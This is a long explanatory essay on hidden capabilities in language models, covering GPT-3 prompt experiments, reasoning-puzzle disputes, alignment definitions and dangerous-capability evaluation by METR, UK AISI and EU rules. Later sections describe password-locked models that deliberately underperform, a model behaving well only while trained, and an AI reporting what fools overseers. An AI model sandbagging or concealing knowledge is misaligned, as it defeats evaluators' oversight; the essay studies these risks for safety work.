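If that is right, a prompt that works and one that fails may draw out different habits of imitation. Neither habit would be the model's real ability, so there may be no hidden ability that the failed prompt missed.

A commenter called janus, whose blog expanded on Reynolds and McDonell's experiments, agreed that GPT-3 had no central store of skills and offered the list-sorting scores as evidence. But janus also took the enthusiast's view of those scores, that GPT-3 had learned to sort and the English prompt failed to make use of that ability. Janus didn't know whether the English prompt triggered a worse method or a corrupted version of the same one, and the scores can't be used to tell which, because either would produce them.

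The essay predicted that larger language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model solved an open problem in 2026, which counts against both forecasts, although that model had received a kind of training that GPT-3 never had. The essay holds up better as a description of GPT-3, because a model whose score at sorting five numbers depends so heavily on the layout doesn't have the skill in the way a person does.

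### Accounts of what an ability is

Part of this dispute is about the word "ability", which linguists and philosophers had argued over long before GPT-3. Since Noam Chomsky, linguists have distinguished competence from performance. According to *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, competence is roughly what somebody can do under favourable conditions, and performance is what they do when outside factors interfere. Someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read it but still has the ability to read.

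The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that the way testers administer a task can conceal what a machine can do. The paper also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's incidental demands can mask a language model's capabilities. Gwern makes a similar point in his heading without using the terminology.

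It is hard to decide which factors are outside ones. A space at the end of a prompt has nothing to do with subtracting 38 jurors from 60, so it seems fair to ignore the errors it causes. It is less clear whether to ignore errors caused by wording. We normally expect people who understand a subject to cope with a rephrased question, and this is part of what we mean by understanding. A critic can therefore accept the distinction and still deny that wording is just an outside factor.

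Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give a more precise account in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They start from an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they devote much of the paper to defining what trying means for a machine.

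This account suits the GPT-3 cases well. When GPT-3 responded to a French sentence with another French sentence, it was not trying to translate in any useful sense, so the failure shows little about its French. When it worked on a sum and forgot to carry a 1, it was trying, so the failure counts as evidence against its ability. The account's requirement that a model succeed "reliably" rules out the answer about four cookies, along with most things that take 20 attempts. The account helps less in borderline cases. A model that is playing a weak student and gets a problem wrong might be trying to solve it, or might be giving a wrong answer on purpose.

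Some recent technical papers also include reliability in their definitions of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success. Below a threshold close to zero, success is effectively impossible, and above a higher threshold, the model can solve the task dependably. The paper doesn't count the tasks in between, which the model sometimes solves, as stable capability. A task that a base model solves once in 100 attempts would belong in this middle group, where it is misleading to say either that the model "can" or that it "can't" solve the task.

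*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test questions. It warns against treating one failed question as a missing capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unstable completion or a program that parsed the answer incorrectly. Gwern would presumably agree. But on this definition one correct answer can't establish a capability either, which largely removes the asymmetry in his claim that sampling can show an ability but not its absence.

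### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same argument arose again in June 2025, over much stronger models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

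The models did well on small puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time, but every model's success rate fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. Close to that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning, and suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers. OpenAI had drawn a similar but much more modest conclusion about GPT-3 when every prompt it tried on Word in Context failed.

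Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and attributes the failures to the design of the tests. Its best objection was that Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, a puzzle that has no solution. The researchers have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs, but they point out that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

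Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to avoid running out. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a 12-disk solution, but Lawsen concedes that most of the models collapsed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas an answer that had only been cut short would have been correct up to the point where it stopped.

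For the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, Lawsen asked for a short computer program that prints the moves, rather than the moves themselves. Several models did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for a proper statistical test. By Gwern's standard, this proves that the models could write down the method, which they had probably seen many times in training, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake. The Apple researchers objected that a maths student who has to integrate by hand doesn't pass the exam by using software, but they and Lawsen had different abilities in mind, and each side was right about its own.

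Apple's own follow-up tests are more informative, because they removed possible causes of failure one at a time. When the prompt included the solution method, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help DeepSeek-R1 either. It failed on eight disks, though it had solved 18.2% of those puzzles with ordinary random sampling.

A collapse like this needn't mean that a model's ability stops at a certain puzzle size. Suppose the model gets each move right with a probability of 99.73%, independently of the others. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the model would solve 92% of puzzles with five disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten. But this can't be the whole explanation. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. If the error rate per move were constant, the first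 mistake would come at about the same point in both.

Other groups then tried different prompts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue did worse and began to struggle at four. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time through software and see the result before choosing the next. This didn't prevent or delay the collapse.

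On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four when it was given only puzzles that have a solution. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also report that it had little difficulty with puzzles that use a boat for two, which would include the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed. They used a different model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone. But the earlier failures on this puzzle clearly didn't show a limit of reasoning models in general.

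The failures on the Tower of Hanoi are much stronger evidence. They persisted with a prompt that contained the method, a different temperature, shorter answers and a view of the board after every move. These attempts are far more independent than ten rewordings of one question, so they make it quite likely that the models of 2025 could not reliably solve a tower of eight or more disks by working through it themselves.

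Even so, a system that included a language model solved a tower of 20 disks that November. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the system made more than a million correct moves in a row.

It hands each move to a fresh run of the model, discards replies that show signs of trouble, and repeats the step until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes.

Voting reduces errors very quickly. If a run picks the right move with probability p and otherwise always makes the same wrong one, the right move is the first to lead by k votes with probability

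pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote is wrong about once in 100 million steps, so the system would finish all 1,048,575 moves about 99% of the time. Without voting, its chance of finishing would be practically zero. The real figures will differ because a model's mistakes are not fully independent, but voting is how a model that can't finish eight disks alone can help solve 20.

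*LEAD* (2026) makes such failures on the puzzle easier to diagnose by including the best strategy in the prompt and requiring the model to write down each move and the resulting position. A researcher can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded its effect incorrectly.

Whether the model in the million-move system "can" solve the 20-disk puzzle depends on what counts as part of the model. The model chose every move, but people had divided the task into single steps and designed the vote that caught its mistakes. The same question arose in 2020 with Robertson's list sum, when he did by hand what the later system did automatically.

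## How safety researchers took up the claim

For GPT-3's users, an ability that the model rarely showed was a wasted opportunity. People concerned about dangerous AI worried that a test could miss such an ability and that somebody could find it later. Many of them read LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers and amateurs discuss each other's work, and some had spent July 2020 playing AI Dungeon.

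One LessWrong user had the game play the physicist Stephen Hawking and asked him how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. Hawking answered eight. The game then also wrote the user's next line, which told Hawking that he was wrong and the answer was three. The user concluded that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on", and quoted Gwern's heading about sampling in support. One exchange can't show how often this happens, but the wrong answer probably wasn't due to an inability to count to three, since the game went on to give the right one.

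### The overhang argument

Gwern drew a larger conclusion from the same premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing larger and training on more data. He described GPT-3's benchmark scores as "sabotaged by bad prompts & data tokenization problems". He also wrote that the question was whether there is any way GPT might work, not whether a critic can find a way it doesn't. This closely resembles his remark about prompts, but here he used it to forecast that if the scores understate GPT-3, people who rely on them will also be surprised by its successors. However, nostalgebraist pointed out that bad prompts can also exaggerate progress, because larger models cope with them better.

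The word "overhang" came from Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. In a July 2020 post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, he defined it as a period in which people can already build AI that would transform the world but haven't realised it. When somebody does realise it, the AI they build is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared this period had begun. He thought GPT-3's obvious economic value would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

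Jones was writing about models that nobody had built yet, and his argument doesn't depend on prompts, but the same reasoning applies to an existing model that lacks only the right prompt. In that case the surprise could come much faster, because a new prompt takes almost no effort to write and works on every copy of the model already in use. Anyone who had tested text-davinci-002 on word problems without "Let's think step by step" would have badly underestimated what its users could soon do with it.

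A later participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people would tend to think AI systems safer than they were, because an hour of experimenting with prompts still brought large gains. This would happen unless testers at the time were already better at drawing out abilities than engineers would be over the next two to five years.

Jones's own forecast did badly. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to 100 times the size of GPT-3, and Jones had come to consider his post rather shrill. Gwern replied that the companies could have built such a model but didn't truly believe in scaling. Training runs of that size did come, but only years later.

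### From missing ability to missing alignment

Another LessWrong post from the summer of 2020 argued that GPT-3's need for careful prompts was a small example of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Its author cited the prompt experiments, including the one that got GPT-3 to reject nonsense questions.

The author separated ability from alignment by asking whether a better predictor of human writing would solve the problem. When GPT-3 gets a long addition wrong, a better predictor would help, so the model lacks ability. When it continues a French sentence with more French, even a perfect predictor might do the same, because people write pages like that. The prompt doesn't specify what the user wants, so this is a failure of alignment.

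The author expected alignment to become the larger obstacle. Researchers could improve prediction with larger models and more data, but had no comparable method for specifying what they wanted. Suppose a user asks for the design of a cheap fusion generator. Cranks wrote nearly every text that claims to contain one, so a model that imitates people better will write more convincing crank literature, even if it could somehow work out a real design.

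One commenter objected that "the alignment problem" was coming to mean any difference between an existing system and an ideal one. The commenter saw text completion as just a feature of the API, and thought OpenAI could collect feedback from users and train a version that did what they asked, perhaps with a few months of work. OpenAI did later train its models to follow instructions, and GPT-4's steady scores on Word in Context suggest that wording came to matter much less. But feedback helps less with the fusion generator, because the people giving it can't tell a working design from a plausible one.

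### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy took up this harder case in March 2021. She called for research on "aligning narrowly superhuman models", meaning models that could outperform at least some people at a particular task.

Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 had taken in a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit. Instead, it played a "strange improv game" in which it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. She wrote that certain prompts gave "suggestive evidence" that GPT-3 could use its medical knowledge to help. This is the prompt programmers' argument, though she doesn't name any of them.

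She also raised a problem they had mostly been able to ignore. Gwern could check whether GPT-3 had added two numbers correctly, but a patient who knows less medicine than the model can't tell whether its advice is the best it could give. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because a win or a loss is a clear enough signal to train a program far beyond human level.

Cotra proposed to study the problem by "sandwiching" a model between two groups. In a translation study, people fluent in both French and English would first fine-tune a model to show how well it can translate with good training. People who barely know one of the languages would then try to get an equally good result from the model. They could divide the work among themselves or have other models explain difficult terms. The difference between the two results would show how much of the model's ability the second group had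 failed to bring out.

Making the model larger didn't count, because the aim was to get more out of the ability it already had. The closest existing work was a 2020 project in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posters had written, but people could still judge them fairly easily.

Cotra acknowledged that her plan didn't directly address the risk she considered scariest, a model that behaves well during training because it knows it is being trained and later causes a catastrophe. She hoped that researchers working with real models would notice milder versions of this behaviour first.

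### The Codex paper's definition

In July 2021, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex, GPT-3's relative for writing computer code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). An appendix to the paper turned the distinction between ability and alignment into a definition that people could test. A model counts as capable of a task X if either of these conditions holds:

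- Somebody can get it to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, by altering the network directly ("model surgery"), or by any other technique that draws on abilities "latent in the model" and doesn't add new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and it would need to do X in order to do Y.

A model is misaligned with its user's intentions if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell whether the user wants A or B.

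The two conditions for ability are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither may still be capable of X. In this respect, the definition keeps Gwern's asymmetry between success and failure. But Gwern used a working prompt to defend GPT-3 against people who said it couldn't do something. Under the new definition, the same prompt can count against a model, because it shows that the model could have done better for its user.

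Chen and colleagues applied the definition to bugs. They had 158 programming problems, each with automatic tests, and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. In one problem, the task is to list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. The faulty solution is written for inputs where the planet nearer the Sun comes first. It correctly returns Saturn and Uranus for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing when it should return Venus.

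The researchers gave Codex three example problems with either correct or faulty solutions before each new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty solutions. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. The researchers tried adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little.

In the definition, A is correct code and B is buggy code. Codex's results on prompts with correct solutions show that it is capable of A. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it solves 70 of the problems after correct examples and 50 after faulty ones. Then on at least 20 problems it wrote a wrong solution after a faulty prompt although it could write a correct one. The true number might be higher, since Codex could solve more than 70 with a better prompt.

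The model must also be able to tell when the user wants correct code. The argument is weaker here because Chen and colleagues assumed this ability without testing it. They thought it would be easy to fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction in the comment.

They also considered that the faulty examples might have confused the model, much as a stray space had confused GPT-3. In that case, Codex wouldn't be capable of writing good code after such a prompt. They thought this was unlikely to matter much because the bugs were common ones, such as off-by-one errors, and Codex had seen plenty of poor code in training.

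The gap between the two kinds of prompt widened as the models grew. This fits the idea that Codex continues code in the style of the code before it, since a better predictor will be better at matching careless code. Sabeti had suggested something similar about GPT-3's stories, but the Codex experiment is much stronger evidence because automatic tests decided which solutions were right.

The paper doesn't cite Reynolds and McDonell, and the appendix gives no source for using prompts to test ability. It cites other alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, for the idea of alignment. By July 2021 the idea about prompts was familiar enough that the missing citation doesn't show where the authors got it.

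### Barnes's tests for misalignment

Later in 2021, Beth Barnes of OpenAI, who had worked on the Codex definition, published a call for research on evaluating alignment and offered funding and advice. She saw a sign of obvious misalignment when a model did significantly better at a different temperature, or with a prompt that added no information about the task. To judge whether a prompt added information, she suggested asking whether it would also help a human.

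This condition classifies the GPT-3 experiments fairly well. A bilingual person doesn't need the labels "French:" and "English:" to translate a sentence, so Curie's large gain from them would count as misalignment. Robertson's questions about splitting a list would help a person who didn't know the method, so GPT-3's improvement after them doesn't show that it had been failing to use an ability it already had. The phrase "Let's think step by step" is harder to classify because it contains no information about the problem but might remind a hasty student to be careful.

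Barnes was also more willing than Gwern to say what models couldn't do. She thought the largest language models of 2021 probably couldn't do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits or keep track of many characters and conditions. She thought they could probably spell almost perfectly, say "I don't know", and tell common misconceptions from correct answers to fairly well-known questions. These were informed judgments rather than measurements, but calling a model misaligned for failing at a task requires first judging that it could have succeeded.

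Barnes later co-founded METR, an organisation that tests whether AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous. Filan (2024) interviewed her in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, partly about whether models show their full capabilities.

### Fine-tuning as a test of ability

Researchers at OpenAI, unlike GPT-3's early users, could fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. In fine-tuning, a program gives the model a task, checks how probable the model makes the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that answer more probable. It repeats this for every example, often several times. Nobody has to guess which wording will work, and a model that had been imitating somebody ignorant is trained directly to give the right answers.

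A failure after fine-tuning is therefore usually stronger evidence than a failed prompt. Suppose a tester again gives a model a 50% chance of having some ability. A failed prompt may barely change that estimate. But if fine-tuning has an 80% chance of bringing out the ability when the model has it, one failed run lowers the estimate to 17%. The 80% is a guess, and a run can fail because it uses too few examples, bad settings or wrong answers. One commenter on Barnes's post accepted failed fine-tuning as some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but thought it hard to be highly confident.

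Success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model the task. The Codex definition is meant to rule this out by requiring much less data than the original training used. A thousand examples of 100 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, or one three-millionth of what GPT-3 was trained on. That is too little text to teach a model French, so a model that translates well after such training must have learned nearly all its French before.

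The same thousand examples could easily teach a model to answer every question with "blue", or to swap the labels "positive" and "negative". The relevant comparison is between how much the model would have to learn to do the task and how much the examples could teach it. Barnes admitted that she had no precise definition of fine-tuning light enough to reveal knowledge without adding any, and said a clearer criterion would be useful.

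Researchers can check by testing the model on things the examples couldn't have taught it. If they fine-tune it on French sentences about cooking and it then translates legal French correctly, the legal vocabulary can't have come from those examples. They could also train a much weaker model on the same data. If that model does just as well, both models probably learned the task from the examples.

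Improvement on one task can also show that a model has the ability to do another. Barnes gave the example of a model that gets better at adding three-digit numbers after very light fine-tuning. To do this it presumably has to add single digits. If it still fails when asked directly to add two single digits, it isn't using an ability that it has. She expected this to happen fairly often, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything except the task in the fine-tuning examples.

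A commenter pointed out a flaw in this kind of reasoning. From the outside, researchers can rarely be sure that a model needs to do X to do Y, because it may be using another method that combines X with something else. Barnes agreed that the argument needs assumptions about what happens inside the model. She compared the hardest cases to subconscious knowledge, which people can use but can't report or train themselves to report.

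### What a model knows and doesn't report

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in December 2021, is about this kind of knowledge. Christiano had written about "inaccessible information" in AI systems in June 2020, before the AI Dungeon dialogues, so this line of research began separately.

The report imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible action, and people choose the actions that lead to good pictures. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with a camera so that the picture still looks right. To predict the picture correctly, the AI may have to represent the theft somewhere in its network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train the AI to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

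This is a different problem from getting GPT-3 to translate. The AI in the vault may do its task perfectly and predict every camera picture correctly, but people still lack a true report about something they can't see for themselves.

Fine-tuning on questions and answers doesn't obviously solve the problem, because people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. The AI could give those answers by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person looking at the camera pictures would believe. The two methods agree on every example in the training data and differ only when the pictures fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. The report works through many proposed training methods and looks for a situation in which each would fail. It is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real models know things that they don't report.

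### How much ability was hidden?

One LessWrong commenter on Cotra's proposal was unsure whether GPT-3 contained good medical advice for researchers to draw out, and described two extremes. GPT-3 might have an accurate picture of medicine and a separate picture of the mistakes people make, in which case training could get it to leave out the mistakes. Or it might have learned what many kinds of people say about illness without distinguishing the true statements from the false ones. Its trainers would then have to supply the truth themselves, and the project would be "basically doomed". The commenter thought GPT-3 was at some unknown point between the two.

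Fine-tuning could help locate that point. Suppose doctors corrected the model's answers about heart disease. If its advice about skin disease also improved, the model probably had some general way of separating sound medicine from rumour. If only its answers about heart disease improved, the doctors had more likely taught it what they knew. Cotra's essay reports no such experiment on health advice. The best evidence of hidden ability came from translation, arithmetic and programming, where testers could check the answers. It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to medicine, where most users can't check them.

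Another commenter rejected the claim that bringing out an ability makes a model better aligned. The commenter argued that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was "more capable at performing many tasks" but no more aligned, because researchers still could not control what kind of goals a model develops internally. The Codex definition implies the opposite, since it counts a model as less misaligned when the model uses more of its existing ability for the user.

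The disagreement matters in practice because work that makes models more useful can also attract money to build stronger ones. Cotra took this risk seriously, and estimated that the world was spending about 100 times as much on AI as on the kind of research she proposed. Each dollar of that research would therefore have to attract about $100 of new investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. She thought this unlikely, but conceded that an exciting demonstration would do more to attract investors than any written argument.

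## Testing a model before release when failure proves little

AI Dungeon players were getting GPT-3 to write out its steps about five weeks after OpenAI opened the API in June 2020. Jason Wei and colleagues published their chain-of-thought results 19 months after the API opened. A test of GPT-3 on word problems before its release would have produced a score that users could later beat without changing the model.

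A score from before release is therefore a lower bound. It shows that people can get at least this much out of the model. That is enough for a company that wants to advertise its product. It is not enough for one that worries about helping criminals break into computer networks, because the danger depends on the most that anybody could get out of the model. Let s be the model's score on a dangerous task, m the most that anyone could add by using or modifying the same model more skilfully, and T the score at which releasing it becomes too dangerous. The company needs to know that

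s + m < T

but an ordinary test measures only s. GPT-3's early users showed that m could be large and that the model's makers might not know it.

### Abilities that nobody thought to test

A developer can know a good deal about a model in advance and still not know what it can do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe both sides of this from inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. As developers add data, parameters and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly that they can forecast it before training. Performance on a particular task can stay flat and then jump. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full-size model got 80%. (Part of the jump probably comes from the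 marking, since an answer with two correct digits out of three counts as wrong.)

Ganguli and colleagues tested language models on predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, a task they think no language model should do, to show how an ability can go unnoticed. They described real defendants from Broward County, Florida, in the wording of an earlier experiment with human participants. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built for this purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

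Nobody had set out to give the model this ability, and a company listing tests to run would probably not have thought to test for it. Gwern worried that a tester might use the wrong prompt for a known task. Here the tester also has to think of the task, and low scores on every listed test don't show whether the model can do a task that isn't on the list.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, writes that no known procedure "can rule out surprises" about a model's abilities when a developer decides whether to deploy it. He treats chain of thought in GPT-3 as the clearest case. He dates its discovery to several months after GPT-3's broad release, later than the players' posts but earlier than the first published scores. A company that waited for research papers would have learned of the ability long after some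 of its customers did.

Bowman takes some failures to point to real weaknesses. He notes that models kept failing at some simple things, such as handling negation, even when researchers tried in good faith to get them to succeed. An evaluator can therefore use such failures to argue that a model lacks an ability, but can't prove it. Bowman also warns that one success, especially a hand-picked one, is weak evidence of a general ability.

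### What European rules ask for

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act. It covers elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". These methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. Examples include better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and more computing power for each answer.

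Signing the code is voluntary. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that the European Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. In a statement on the same site, people who drafted the safety chapter say they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

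"State-of-the-art" is a sensible legal standard, since nobody can use a method that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't solve the problem GPT-3 raised. In May 2020, the state of the art was a prompt with a few dozen solved examples, so a company could have met the standard without ever asking the model to write out its steps.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found that their reports included measures such as flexible token limits in hacking tests, and scores for five attempts instead of one in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both measures give the model more chances to succeed, much as ranking 20 completions did for GPT-3.

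### Choosing the task and the attacker

METR, which Beth Barnes co-founded, published a more detailed procedure. In an interview with Filan, she explains how it differs from a benchmark, which is usually just a set of questions. Her team starts from a way an AI system could cause serious harm and works backwards to the abilities the system would need. The team then writes down how to run the tests and how much assurance a given result provides.

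METR's (2024) example protocol covers systems that could carry out harmful projects on a computer from start to finish, without a person doing the hard parts. It leaves out other dangers, such as a model that gives an expert useful advice on engineering a virus. A model could pass every test in the protocol and still be dangerous in that way, so readers of the result need to know which dangers the tests were meant to cover.

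The evaluator must also decide what outsiders could do to the model. If a company publishes the parameters, or someone steals them, others can fine-tune the model as they like. If customers can only send prompts, they can't retrain it, but thousands of them may try wordings that no tester thought of. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A novice may not notice that a model's recipe is wrong, while a chemist might correct it.

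### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

METR (2024) also wrote guidelines for elicitation, under which the evaluator tries out improvements on a development set of tasks and takes the score from a separate test set. This is the usual precaution against inflating the score with a prompt that happens to work well on the tasks used to choose it.

METR's minimum is a model with basic training in following instructions and using tools. It should be able to reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and keep track of a job too long for its context window. Scaffolding is the program that connects a model to such tools and returns the results to it. If several versions of the model or the scaffolding exist, the evaluator should use whichever performs best.

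UK AISI's similar list of techniques includes prompting the model to divide up a task, choosing among several candidate answers, and having groups of model copies criticise each other's work. The GPT-3 experiments used early versions of many of these methods, such as ranking, Robertson's two sessions for adding up a list, and the three-part prompt for Word in Context.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends allowing many attempts when an attacker could also make many, as in writing code. Someone attacking a server can often see at once whether an attempt worked, so a model that succeeds once in 100 tries may be good enough for them. Someone who receives 100 different recipes for a poison can't easily tell which one works.

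Repetition also reduces the effect of luck. METR found that results can vary a lot between runs, even with the same prompt and a temperature of zero. An evaluator may want 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval still includes the threshold, METR's protocol allows the evaluator either to run all the tasks again, correcting for analyzing the data more than once, or to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

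### Fine-tuning and planted abilities

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this directly by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then trying to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best of the methods tried.

The researchers knew the abilities were there, so when a method found nothing, the method had failed. With an ordinary model, an evaluator can't tell a failed search from a missing ability. METR suggests trying the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model, and on a well-known model whose approximate score the evaluator can predict. Success on these models doesn't guarantee that the procedure will find every ability in a new one, because a password lock is an artificial obstacle and natural obstacles may be harder or easier to remove.

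A model might also underperform on purpose, a possibility the EU Code covers when it tells companies to minimise deception during testing.

### Reading the transcripts

METR wants someone to read every test run that fell short of full marks and write down why the model failed. Under the guidelines, a failure counts as spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly all tasks. Examples include a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, and a model that refuses on ethical grounds, doesn't know today's date, or submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. Refusals count as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Gwern's 2020 list of causes had the same purpose, to find out whether a failure was due to the tester or the model.

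METR calls a failure real if it has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Other failures can be fixed on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes on other tasks. The evaluator should work on these failures with the development set, then either correct any that remain in the test or leave them uncorrected.

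When a failure is spurious, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and the transcripts show that 25 of the 80 failures were spurious. The raw score is 20%. Counting all 25 as successes gives 45%. If repaired runs would succeed as often as the other 75 did, the score would be about 27%. The 45% figure is almost certainly too high, but counting this way avoids the repairs, and overestimating the model's ability is the more cautious error.

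Reading transcripts is slow, and UK AISI produces thousands of them when it tests models on long tasks. Its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) reports early results from studying them. METR also admits that its categories come from experience and that it had not tested the full method when it published the guidelines.

### How much later techniques add

Once the evaluator has done all this, the remaining question is how much somebody else could still add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated this for techniques that people had already invented. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique lifts a model trained with an amount of computation C to a performance that would otherwise have taken C′, then

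compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The estimate for chain of thought comes from results for Google's PaLM. On some sets of maths problems, having the 62-billion-parameter version write out its steps improved results more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. The gain from chain of thought is therefore estimated as equivalent to about nine times the training computation.

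| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 | a set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times as high |
| Chain of thought | about 9 | maths word problems | none | 10 times as high |
| Learning to use a web browser | about 13 | questions needing long answers | 0.01% | unchanged |
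| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 | maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Training on human instructions and feedback | more than 3,900 | following instructions | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so far more people can improve a model than could train one.

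The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that favored their own techniques. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the gain from chain of thought, and newer models showed smaller gains. The figure of 3,900 measures how often people preferred the model's replies, which is what the training rewarded, and the same training brought no gain on many ordinary tests. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

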